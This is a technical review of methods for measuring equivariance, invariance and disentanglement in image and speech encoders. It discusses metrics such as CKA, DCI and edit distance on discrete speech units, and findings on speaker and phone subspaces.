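A perfect score doesn't show that the movement follows a useful rule, because the match between Y and Y' could be an arbitrary lookup table with a separate entry for each embedding. If every input has a unique embedding, the score is 1 even after shuffling the pairs so that each original is matched with the transformed version of another image. This happened when the researchers applied the test to the unfiltered images. The same problem makes mutual information unusable for real encoders, whose continuous embeddings almost never repeat. An invariant encoder also scores 1, just as it does with a probe that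 copies the old embedding.

For real networks, the researchers therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues had introduced for comparing networks. They computed the similarity between each pair of embeddings before the transformation and again after it. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two lists after both are centred. If the rule is a rotation or reflection of the embedding space, the pairwise similarities don't change and CKA equals 1.

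Schlesinger and colleagues compared four networks that process sets of points in space. They measured equivariance with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and local equivariance error, and lower values mean greater equivariance on both. In one case, CKA detected equivariance that the local equivariance error failed to detect.

| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
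| Trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained on unrotated data | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The local error ranks the provably equivariant network last because the test used the wrong rule for how its outputs should change. The local error ranks the untrained network first because that network's output hardly changes with its input. CKA ranks all four networks in the expected order.

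Only a certain kind of rule guarantees a perfect CKA score. If the rule stretches or shears the embeddings, CKA can fall even though the rule is exact and linear. When the inputs are brightened by 1.5, CKA is 0.93 for toy encoder C, which follows such a rule, and 0.95 for E, which follows none. Scores below 1 therefore don't reliably rank encoders by how well they follow a rule. A perfect score isn't enough to establish a rule either, since it shows only that the pairwise similarities among the tested inputs stayed the same, and they also stay the same for an invariant encoder.

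Schlesinger and colleagues report two further blind spots. When they relabelled a filter's outputs without losing any information, CKA dropped to 0.04 while mutual information stayed perfect. They also thinned out the activations of a rotation-equivariant network, which caused aliasing and raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217. CKA stayed above 0.999 in both cases, although it does not give every pair a high score, since shuffled pairs gave about 0.07. Aliasing changes every activation slightly but leaves their pairwise similarities almost intact.

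Training on rotated data raised CKA in the last layer for most of the six tasks, with ten training runs for each combination of network and dataset. This agrees with the SEIS results on augmentation, although the two measures detect different kinds of rule. The exception was the task of adding colour to grey photographs, where the researchers suspect that texture matters more than position.

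## Disentanglement: whether changing one factor disturbs the reading of another

Disentanglement means that changing one factor in a picture doesn't disturb a probe's reading of another. An embedding can lack it even when it follows an exact rule as the picture gets brighter. In toy encoder D, for example, brightening makes the class probe label cats as dogs. Researchers define disentanglement in two ways, and an embedding can satisfy one definition but not the other.

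### One coordinate per factor or one subspace per factor

The strict definition gives each factor a coordinate of its own. Plachouras and colleagues write it as two conditions on a coordinate zᵢ and its factor F:

I(zᵢ; z₋ᵢ) = 0 and I(zᵢ; F) = H(zᵢ, F)

Here z₋ᵢ stands for all the other coordinates, I for the information that two quantities share, and H for the total information in the pair. Under the first condition, a coordinate carries no information about the others. The second condition holds only if the coordinate and the factor determine each other exactly.

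An encoder can meet both conditions for every factor only if the factors are independent. Suppose the bright photographs in a collection tend to be blue because many of them show the sky. A coordinate that determines brightness then gives some information about the coordinate that determines hue, which breaks the first condition. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) similarly points out that when factors depend on each other, every part of a perfectly disentangled embedding contains information about several of them.

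*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weaker definition based on transformations. An embedding is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces and each kind of transformation affects only its own subspace. A subspace can have any number of dimensions, and its axes can point in any direction. The paper's example is an object on a small grid that can move horizontally, move vertically or step around a circle of hues. The hue subspace could use one number or three, as long as moving the object leaves those numbers unchanged. If every transformation also acts on its subspace by matrix multiplication, the embedding is linearly disentangled.

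The weaker definition suits factors that don't fit on a line. An encoder can place hue on a circle, which takes two coordinates, and still keep it separate from position. Some factors cannot be separated even under this definition. Rotations around the three axes of space have to share one subspace, because turning an object by 90 degrees around one axis and then around another gives a different result if the order is reversed.

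Toy encoder B, which outputs (y, 2b), is disentangled under both definitions. If it output the sum and difference of these two numbers, it would fail the strict definition but pass the weaker one. Encoder C, which outputs (y, 2by), fails both, because changing the class also reverses the sign of the second number.

### Scores for individual coordinates

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, turned the strict definition into three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). They train one probe per factor and record each coordinate's importance to that probe. For a linear probe, the importance Rᵢⱼ is the size of the weight on coordinate i in the probe for factor j.

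The disentanglement score for coordinate i starts from the share of its importance that goes to each factor, Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ. With K factors, the score is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

A coordinate's disentanglement score equals 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each coordinate by its total importance, so unused coordinates don't count. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns of the matrix, with the logarithm's base equal to the number of coordinates. It equals 1 if a single coordinate is enough to predict the factor. Informativeness is the probe's prediction error.

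Suppose an embedding has three coordinates and two factors, with these importances:

| | Doglikeness | Brightness | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Third coordinate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Completeness | 0.54 | 0.54 | |

The first two coordinates each account for 40% of the total importance and the third accounts for 20%, so the overall disentanglement score is 0.8. Completeness is lower because each factor is spread across two coordinates.

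The mutual information gap, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, doesn't need a probe. For each factor v, it finds the two coordinates that share the most information with the factor and takes the difference:

gap = [I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)] / H(v)

Here z₁ is the most informative coordinate and z₂ the second most informative. The final score averages the gap over all factors. Storing one factor in two identical coordinates reduces that factor's gap to 0, even though no information is lost. The score is designed this way to reward compact embeddings.

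### Why rotation changes the scores

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, doglikeness and brightness, scaled to have the same variance. Each coordinate matters for one factor, so disentanglement and completeness are both 1. If the embedding is rotated by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two factors equally. All four importances become equal and both scores fall to 0, although a linear probe still predicts the factors as well as before.

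The mutual information gap behaves similarly. If two independent yes-or-no factors each have their own coordinate, the score is 1. After the rotation, each coordinate shares half a bit with each factor, so the score drops to 0. Adding and subtracting the two coordinates still recovers both factors perfectly.

Eastwood and Williams note that if the data determine the factors only up to a rotation, informativeness stays valid but disentanglement and completeness don't. Their scores also depend on the probe. They compared methods on drawings of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values, and gave every method ten coordinates. Their probes were lasso, a linear model that favours small sets of coordinates, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

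| Method | Disentanglement, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and InfoGAN learns codes that control an image generator. Changing the probe raised every disentanglement score and reversed whether the variational autoencoder or InfoGAN had the lower error. A later extension, *DCI-ES* (2022), therefore also measures how powerful a probe must be to read the factors.

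In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) replace alignment with a score that a rotation doesn't change. For each factor, they repeatedly remove the dimension that contributes least to predicting that factor. This identifies the factor's subspace and the importance of each direction in it. They then measure how much the subspaces of different factors overlap. The rotated embedding above gets a perfect score because its two factors still lie at right angles.

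A linear probe can read one factor without interference from another even when the two factors move the embedding in directions that are not at right angles. Suppose an encoder outputs (y + b, 2b), where y is the class and b is the brightness. Changing the class moves the embedding along (1, 0), and changing the brightness moves it along (1, 2). The probe can still recover the class exactly by subtracting half the second number from the first.

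### More dimensions than factors

*Who Guards the Guardians?* tests how these scores behave when an embedding has more dimensions than there are factors. It uses artificial encoders built from known factors, so the correct score is known in advance. One encoder mixes all five factors into every coordinate. The DCI disentanglement score for this encoder rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the encoder was equally entangled throughout. Someone comparing a short embedding with a long one could therefore mistake the effect of length for better disentanglement.

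DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores can also be high when a representation is missing factors. The paper proves that if an encoder represents some factors perfectly and drops the rest, both scores approach 1 as the sample grows. No coordinate helps to predict a dropped factor, so that factor has no weight in the average. In one of the paper's experiments, however, the disentanglement score fell steadily as factors were dropped. The difference may come from how a probe distributes importance when no coordinate is useful for prediction. The informativeness score does show the loss, so the three scores need to be read together.

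The mean correlation coefficient pairs each factor with one coordinate and averages the strength of the correlations, so it can be high by chance. With many coordinates and few samples, some coordinate will correlate with any factor even if the coordinates are random. The expected score for random numbers grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of coordinates and n the number of samples. With half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. In a review of 62 papers, the mean correlation coefficient was the most common of the three main metrics, appearing in 25 papers.

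The coefficient can also be too low. If an encoder stores each factor as a sine and a cosine, neither coordinate alone matches the factor, although the pair determines it. As the number of coordinates per factor rose from two to ten, the score for such distributed codes fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1.

The paper advises testing a random encoder of the same size and treating the correlation coefficient as unreliable once there is more than one coordinate for every ten samples. SimCLR has 2,048 dimensions, so it needs at least 20,480 images, but more images don't fix the inflated DCI score. With three colour factors, SimCLR has 683 dimensions per factor, far beyond the ratio of ten in the experiment. The paper tested only artificial encoders, so it is still uncertain how the scores behave in trained encoders of that size.

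### Transforming one factor and reading another

Plachouras and colleagues measure disentanglement without scoring individual coordinates. They train a multilayer probe to predict one factor, such as saturation, from ordinary photographs, then transform another factor, such as brightness, in the test photographs and record how much the probe's error changes. A change near zero counts as good disentanglement. Hue, saturation and brightness give six ordered pairs, and the researchers report results separately for four ranges of shift, from strongly negative to strongly positive.

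With a linear probe, an encoder passes the test if changing one factor moves the embedding only within the null space of the probe that reads the other. Rotating the embedding and the probe's weights together doesn't affect this, so the result doesn't depend on the encoder's choice of axes. Changing one factor deliberately also breaks any correlation between the two factors in the original photographs.

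A multilayer probe makes the test more lenient than either definition of disentanglement. On toy encoder C, a probe that multiplies the two numbers reads brightness correctly for both dogs and cats, so C passes. An encoder that gave every picture the same embedding would also pass, because its probe would always predict the average and the error would not change. A low score is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement unless the probe could read the factor to begin with.

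Plachouras and colleagues found that DINO disentangled the colour factors consistently well. It was also informative about them, so this result was not just due to probes that were already too inaccurate to get much worse. Supervised vision transformers and I-JEPA did poorly, with large changes in error for most pairs of factors. For example, hue shifts disturbed their readings of brightness, and vice versa.

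SimCLR separated hue from saturation well, but changing the brightness disrupted the saturation probe, while changing the saturation had little effect on the brightness probe. An encoder that represented colourfulness instead of saturation could produce this pattern. In the standard hue-saturation-value system, colourfulness is saturation multiplied by brightness, so a pixel with a saturation of 0.5 and a brightness of 0.8 has a colourfulness of 0.4. Halving the brightness halves the colourfulness, so a probe that relied on colourfulness would give a saturation of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Changing the saturation would not affect a separate brightness coordinate. Nobody has tested whether SimCLR represents colour this way.

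DINO's strong disentanglement is compatible with its poor recovery of hue shifts. If its embedding moves little when the hue changes, the readings of saturation and brightness are also less likely to change. Weak sensitivity to hue could explain part of DINO's strong disentanglement, but not why its hue readings stay stable when the other factors change.

### Other reasons for the error to change

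A probe can fail because the transformed images are unlike its training data. The probes learned from ordinary photographs, and the strongest shifts make images much brighter or more vivid. Outside its training range, a multilayer probe's output depends on how its layers happen to extrapolate. Kutluozen and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy in a simulation, where the factor being read was itself out of range.

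One way to check this is to train a second probe on a mixture of ordinary and transformed photographs. If it reads saturation correctly at every brightness, the embedding separates saturation from brightness in a form the probe can use, and the first probe had not learned to use it. If the second probe also fails, the problem is more likely in the embedding. Smaller shifts are also more informative than extreme ones because they leave the images closer to the training data.

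The transformation itself can change the factor that the probe is reading. An image stores red, green and blue values between 0 and 1, and anything above 1 is set to 1. An orange pixel with the values (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) has a hue of 30 degrees and a saturation of 0.5. Doubling its brightness gives (1.6, 1.2, 0.8), which becomes (1, 1, 0.8), a pale yellow with a hue of 60 degrees and a saturation of 0.2.

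A saturation shift can also change the brightness. The image library the researchers used adjusts saturation by moving the picture's colours towards or away from those of a grey copy. Doubling the orange pixel's saturation this way raises its brightness from 0.80 to 0.96, because brightness in this colour system is the largest of the red, green and blue values.

An accurate probe would register these changes, so if the test compares its reading with the value from the original photograph, it counts a correct answer as an error. Recalculating the factor after the transformation solves this problem, but the description of the test doesn't mention doing so. Every encoder received the same kinds of transformation, so cut-off pixels can't by themselves explain why SimCLR and DINO differ. They could still distort the ranking by lowering the scores of encoders that track the true colours most closely.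 Darkening offers a cleaner comparison because halving the red, green and blue values changes neither hue nor saturation, except through rounding.

Hue causes a further problem because grey has no hue. The formula for hue divides by the difference between a pixel's largest and smallest colour values, which is zero for grey, so software usually fills in 0, the code for red. Hue is also unstable for nearly grey pixels. The RGB values (0.51, 0.50, 0.50) have a hue of 0 degrees and (0.50, 0.51, 0.50) a hue of 120 degrees, although the two pixels look almost the same.

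Hue became harder to read from supervised vision transformers and SimCLR as saturation fell. Plachouras and colleagues describe this as matching human perception. An encoder without any entanglement should show the same pattern, because lowering saturation removes hue from the picture. The masked autoencoder and I-JEPA did not follow this pattern. A probe can sometimes guess the original hue of a fully grey photograph from its content, for instance by recognising grass, so a stable hue reading at zero saturation would be evidence of such guessing rather than of disentanglement.

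### The impossibility theorem

Much of the research on disentanglement tried to obtain it without labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Their theorem covers two or more independent factors z with a continuous distribution. It establishes that there are infinitely many invertible functions g for which

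- g(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every coordinate of g(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere.

Someone who sees only the images therefore can't tell whether z or g(z) generated them, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* points out that even unlimited data would not help. An embedding that is disentangled for one set of factors is entangled for the other. In the simplest example, two independent factors with bell-shaped distributions of equal width form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and the cloud looks the same after a rotation by 45 degrees.

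The theorem still allows disentanglement in practice, provided that something other than the images favours the right factors, such as the network's design, labels, or knowledge of which images share a factor. Pretrained encoders often have such help, from labels in supervised training or from the paired copies of each image in SimCLR.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods based on variational autoencoders with six settings, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Settings that worked well on one set of images did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another set only 59.3% of the time.

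Researchers tested whether disentanglement reduces the need for labels by training probes to recover the factors and dividing their accuracy with 100 labelled examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably come with a higher ratio. This is more striking because the probes were boosted decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so should benefit from factors that lie along the axes. But the researchers caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that better ones might behave differently.

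### Evidence of a practical benefit

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that disentanglement helped on a harder task. They used embeddings from 360 models to train 3,600 networks on puzzles similar to Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out a pattern and picks the missing panel. Networks with more disentangled embeddings learned faster from fewer examples. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with models trained on pairs of related images, and again found an advantage only when there were few examples.

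*Disentangling Disentangled Representations* (2024) reports better accuracy than earlier methods in a test that compares training on 100 and 1,000 examples. Its method uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, so the gain could come from the stronger model as well as from disentanglement.

Other results suggest that the strict definition of disentanglement focuses on the wrong property. Across six image datasets and six kinds of model, Geyer and colleagues found that their orthogonality score predicted performance on common tasks better than DCI or the mutual information gap. Some of the correlations that Locatello and colleagues found may be weak because the scores they used penalise useful embeddings that are merely rotated.

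The newest evidence concerns large pretrained encoders. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what an embedding must look like if linear probes trained on some combinations of properties are to work on all the others. They require the probes to classify every combination correctly and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set they learned from. For yes-or-no properties and standard training, they prove that the embedding must then be a sum of one vector per property:

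f(x) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Changing one property must also move the embedding at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other property. This structure is also sufficient for the probes to succeed. It is a form of the weaker definition, since the vectors can point in any direction relative to the coordinate axes.

The next tests used encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images with known properties. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from pictures and captions. In these pretrained encoders, sums of this kind explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the part of the embedding that the probes use, compared with 12% to 42% in a randomly initialised network. The average cosine similarity between the movements for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders and 0.32 in the random network. A similarity of 0 means the movements are at right angles.

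Encoders that came closer to the ideal structure also had more accurate probes on combinations of factor values absent from the probes' training data. This is a correlation across models that differ in size and training data, so better training could have improved both the structure and the probes' accuracy. The test also used new combinations of values that the probes had been trained on. Reading a factor from these is easier than reading it after a brightness shift that takes the image far outside the probe's training data.

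## What the tests show in speech encoders

A speech encoder returns a vector for each short stretch of sound, so researchers must decide how to combine these vectors into one before they can apply the four tests. They must also decide what counts as noise, which depends on the task. An encoder that ignores changes of voice suits transcription but fails at speaker identification, which relies on differences between voices.

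### From many frames to one embedding

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 output a vector of 768 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Researchers call these vectors frames, so a ten-second clip produces about 500 frames. The simplest way to get a single embedding for a clip is to average its frames. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) compares several alternatives layer by layer.

Averaging frame embeddings over time can hide the effect of slowing a recording down. If each embedding depended only on the sound at that moment, stretching the clip to twice its length would double the number of frames but leave the share of frames for each sound unchanged. The average would stay the same, so no probe could recover the amount of stretch from it.

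Real frames also contain information about neighbouring sounds, so their average can reflect timing. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested single frames from the middle of a phone (one speech sound, such as "b") and found information about the phones immediately before and after it, as well as the phone itself.

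Pauses give a probe another way to estimate speech rate. The four-axis study counts pauses as part of a clip's length, so a clip with long pauses has a low rate. The frame average can reveal how much of the clip is silent. But time stretching lengthens words and pauses by the same factor, so the silent share stays the same. A probe that relied on silence could therefore predict natural speech rate fairly well and still miss the effect of stretching.

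Stretching also prevents a direct frame-by-frame comparison, because the hundredth frame of the slower clip no longer matches the hundredth frame of the original. In *Position-Invariant Fine-Tuning of Speech Enhancement Models with Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Meghanani and Hain (2026) used soft dynamic time warping, which matches two sequences of different lengths while keeping each in order. They also point out that the encoder adds information about position to every frame, so even when the lengths are equal, two frames at the same position can look alike whatever sounds they contain.

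To test this, they trained a noise-removal network to make HuBERT's frames for the cleaned-up speech resemble its frames for the original clean speech. In one version, they randomly changed the speed of the clean speech and aligned the two sequences by time warping. A speech recogniser using this version needed about 60,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that took 200,000 steps with ordinary frame-by-frame comparison. The final word error rate on unfamiliar noise fell only from 9.19% to 9.06%, so similarity due to position mainly slowed learning in this experiment.

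### Speech rate, pitch and noise in the four-axis study

Plachouras and colleagues compared eight speech encoders, but they don't state how they pooled the frames or which layer they used. Both choices could affect the rankings.

Whisper predicted speech rate best, followed by HuBERT and UniSpeech. The researchers say accuracy closely tracked encoder size, but x-vector, the smallest encoder, competed with larger ones with a multilayer probe, though not with a linear one. Masked Modeling Duo was among the weakest with a multilayer probe despite its strong results on general audio tasks.

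Encoders that start from a spectrogram, which shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time, generally did worse than Whisper and HuBERT. Plachouras and colleagues attribute this gap to Whisper and HuBERT's focus on meaning. Whisper also takes a spectrogram as input, so the type of input alone can't explain the gap.

Whisper also led at recovering the amount of pitch shift, time stretch and added noise. For time stretch, its fixed input length may have helped. Whisper pads short clips with silence to 30 seconds, so an average over the whole window would reflect how much of it the clip filled, and stretching the clip changes that share. This shortcut wouldn't explain Whisper's lead on pitch or noise.

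Wav2vec 2.0 could not recover pitch shifts but did well on time stretch and noise, so a single parameter equivariance score would hide a large difference between transformations. The noise results are also weak evidence about ordinary background noise, because five eighths of the study's noise range is at or above 0 dBFS.

For several encoders, including AudioMAE and Masked Modeling Duo, a linear probe recovered noise or pitch shifts better than a multilayer one. The multilayer probe could have reproduced any linear probe exactly, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. Its worse score must therefore come from training, for example from overfitting or stopping early, rather than from missing information in the embedding. The study is also inconsistent about x-vector, which it describes as poor with a linear probe and good with a multilayer one on pitch and noise, but then lists among the encoders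 for which the linear probe did better.

Encoders that predicted speech rate well tended to do worse on representation equivariance, most clearly for time stretching, which changes speech rate directly. Plachouras and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some encoders group embeddings tightly by speech rate. This would help a probe predict the rate but make the path from one embedding to another less smooth.

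As with colour in image encoders, copying is a simpler possible explanation. If an encoder holds little information about speech rate, its embedding may hardly change when a clip is stretched. The probe's 512-unit limit may also matter, since smaller encoders generally did better. That limit is enough for the embeddings of x-vector and CLAP, but not for those of HuBERT (768 dimensions) or Masked Modeling Duo (3,840).

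The study tested invariance by adding simulated room reverberation. Representations from AudioMAE, x-vector, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper stayed fairly stable, while those from HuBERT, Masked Modeling Duo and CLAP changed more. Plachouras and colleagues note that AudioMAE reconstructs fine detail whereas Masked Modeling Duo learns higher-level features, and that CLAP's training captions may mention reverberation. Neither explanation accounts for the difference between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which have the same embedding size and were trained on the same corpus.

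The study lists speech rate, pitch and noise among the factors for its disentanglement test, but it reports disentanglement results only for images.

### Stability changes from layer to layer

An encoder produces a different embedding at every layer, so some of the disagreement between encoders may come from comparing different depths. In *INSIDESSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) measured how stable each layer is. They made two altered versions of each clip using random noise, pitch shifts of up to four semitones, volume changes and short silences. Their score is a contrastive loss, which is low when the two versions of a frame resemble each other more than they resemble other frames.

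In HuBERT, the loss fell within the first fifth of the layers and stayed low. WavLM, which resembles HuBERT but also learns to identify clean speech sounds from noisy input, did the same. In the final two layers of wav2vec 2.0, however, the average loss jumped from 1.0 to 3.0, rising for every kind of change. Silenced stretches were hard for both WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 at all depths, since the sound was missing rather than distorted.

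Sadok and Alameda-Pineda conclude that the last layers of wav2vec 2.0 become sensitive to acoustic detail again. But the loss can also rise because different frames become more alike, even if the two versions of each frame stay just as close. They also measured how evenly each layer spreads its variance over the available directions. In wav2vec 2.0's late layers, this evenness fell sharply, almost to the level of a plain spectrogram, which supports the second explanation. Information about pitch also weakened markedly in those layers.

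If Plachouras and colleagues used the final layer of wav2vec 2.0, that choice could explain two of their results for the model. Weak pitch information in that layer would make pitch shifts hard to recover. Embeddings confined to a few directions could also have a high cosine similarity after reverberation because all embeddings are similar to one another, as in the cone effect found in image encoders. Noise and time stretch could still be recovered well from the embeddings, so the encoder can't have lost all information about its input.

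The best layer depends on the task. Linear probes predicted phones best from layers 7 and 8 of HuBERT and WavLM, whereas pitch was easiest to predict from early layers. Comparing two encoders at their final layers can therefore make one look better at transcription and worse at pitch merely because its final layer reflects a later stage of processing.

### What happens to discrete speech units

Many speech systems replace each frame with a number from a fixed list, which lets a language model handle speech much as it handles text. A common method, k-means, divides the frames into K clusters and gives each frame the number of its nearest cluster. Removing repeats then turns a sequence such as 7 7 7 4 4 9 into 7 4 9. Ideally, slowing down the speech only adds repeats, so the shortened sequence stays the same.

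Gat, Kreuk and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Invariant Discrete Representation for Generative Spoken Language Modeling*, tested this with the unit edit distance. They remove repeated units, then count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original clip's units into the altered clip's. They divide the count by the number of frames so that long and short clips count equally, and multiply by 100.

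The tests changed the speed of the speech by up to 20% and its pitch by up to four semitones, simulated rooms of random size, and added background noise 5 to 15 decibels quieter than the speech. The table gives the edit distances for two cluster counts.

| Encoder | Clusters | Time stretch | Pitch shift | Reverberation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 50 | 39.6 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 29.7 |
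| HuBERT | 500 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 39.7 | 36.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 50 | 50.8 | 58.7 | 43.7 | 32.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 500 | 66.1 | 77.0 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| WavLM | 50 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| WavLM | 500 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 45.6 | 33.2 |

These changes are large for alterations that leave the words intact. WavLM's training on noisy speech gave it a small advantage under noise, but HuBERT was more stable under the other three alterations.

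The reverberation results conflict with those of the four-axis study. By cosine similarity, wav2vec 2.0 was stable and HuBERT was not, but by edit distance HuBERT was clearly more stable. Gat and colleagues used the ninth layer of HuBERT and the sixth of wav2vec 2.0, well before the late-layer collapse. Clustering also adapts to the spread of the embeddings, so having all its frames in a narrow cone does not improve an encoder's edit-distance score. Differences in room simulation and pooling may also contribute. Neither encoder can reliably be called more invariant to reverberation until someone measures both scores on the same frames.

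An edit distance depends on the clusters as well as the encoder. A frame near a cluster boundary can change its cluster number after a much smaller movement than a frame in the middle would need. More clusters create more boundaries, which is why all the distances rise when the number of clusters increases from 50 to 500. Gat and colleagues point out that assigning every frame to one cluster would give a perfect distance of zero but a useless representation.

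They then showed that much of the instability can be avoided without changing the encoder. They froze HuBERT and trained a small network to give an altered clip the same units as the original. The CTC loss considers every possible alignment of the two unit sequences, so the clips can differ in length. With 500 units, the best version reduced the distance between the sequences from 50.6 to 36.5 for time stretching and from 58.9 to 40.8 for pitch shifts.

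The new units were also better at distinguishing sounds. The ABX test measures how often a recording of "aba", for instance, is wrongly judged closer to "apa" than to another "aba". When the recordings came from different speakers, the error fell from 6.98% to 5.73%. HuBERT's frames moved exactly as before, so the gain came from a readout that was less sensitive to that movement. Training the encoder as well made the units more stable but worse at distinguishing sounds.

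### Speaker and phone information in separate directions

A readout can more easily be made insensitive to a change of voice if the embedding encodes voices and phones in different directions. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for such directions in three encoders. Two use contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a model to tell the true next frames from distractors. The third uses autoregressive predictive coding (APC), which trains a model to predict a future frame directly.

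Their method has four steps:

1. Average all frames from each speaker, which leaves one vector per speaker.
2. Average all frames of each phone across speakers, which leaves one vector per phone.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the speaker averages differ most, and do the same for the phone averages.
4. Compare the two sets of directions using the absolute value of their cosine similarity.

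In the larger CPC encoder, the average similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction was 0.13, and the highest was 0.26. These directions are nearly at right angles, but so are random directions in a space with 512 dimensions. The closest of 39 random directions to a given one would typically have a similarity of about 0.11. The low similarities alone therefore don't show that training separated speaker information from phone information.

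Removing the speaker directions is a stronger test. For a frame z and a speaker direction v of length 1, the operation is

z′ = z − (zᵀv)v

This subtracts the part of the frame that lies along v. Liu and colleagues removed all 40 speaker directions and trained new linear probes on the result. The table gives error rates in percent before and after the removal.

| Encoder | Speaker error | Phone error | ABX error across speakers |
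|---|---|---|---|
| CPC, large | 0.45 → 82.30 | 25.18 → 25.37 | 4.11 → 3.77 |
| CPC, small | 10.21 → 84.69 | 36.47 → 37.20 | 8.10 → 6.73 |
| APC | 15.47 → 85.47 | 36.29 → 36.75 | 9.83 → 9.24 |

Removing the speaker directions barely reduced the phone probes' accuracy, so a phone probe can ignore those directions almost entirely and still perform nearly as well as the original. The ABX results improved because that test compares whole embeddings, including directions a trained probe could learn to ignore.

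Some speaker information remained, since a speaker error of 82.3% is still far better than the 97.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers. The method removed less speaker information from new voices. With directions learned from 251 other speakers, the speaker error for the large CPC encoder reached only 65.5%. Subtracting the average frame of each recording gave 69.0%, which suggests that much of the information about a voice is a constant shift applied to all frames. Removing the directions still gave a better ABX result than subtracting the average, 3.80% against 4.03%.

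In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) included untrained networks as the missing baseline. They removed the speaker directions one by one, starting with the most important, and recorded how much variance between phones remained. If there were only one speaker direction, at 60 degrees to a single phone direction, removing the speaker direction would leave 75% of the phone variance. Their score, cumulative residual variance, is the area under the resulting curve, so directions with more variance count for more.

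All six trained encoders, including HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, strongly separated speaker directions from phone directions. In an untrained CPC network, the two leading speaker directions lined up closely with the two leading phone directions. However, an untrained HuBERT reached fairly high separation in its last layers, though less than the trained encoders, so architecture alone may account for part of the effect.

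Layers that separated phones from voices better also tended to have more accurate phone probes, with rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.78 within each trained transformer. How evenly the phone averages spread over many directions predicted phone accuracy better, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.90. Separation was not significantly correlated with speaker accuracy in any single encoder. Phone accuracy is therefore only a rough indicator of how well an encoder separates phones from voices, and speaker accuracy indicates very little about it.

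Choi and colleagues found a similar arrangement within individual frames. They calculated a "voicing" direction by subtracting the average frame of unvoiced consonants, such as "p", from that of voiced ones, such as "b". They did this separately for the current phone and the previous one. The directions for different positions were nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can distinguish voicing in the current phone from voicing in its neighbour. Averaging the frames of a whole clip loses this order, because each phone is the current one in some frames and the previous or next one in others.

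### Tokenizers built for stability

A speech tokenizer is the complete system that turns a recording into discrete units, or tokens. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make tokens less sensitive to noise, voice and timing. *NAST* (2024) trained a more robust tokenizer on HuBERT frames, using the same four kinds of alteration as Gat and colleagues. *NormToken* (2026) also targets differences in how long sounds last, by refining its tokens until a model can predict them from text.

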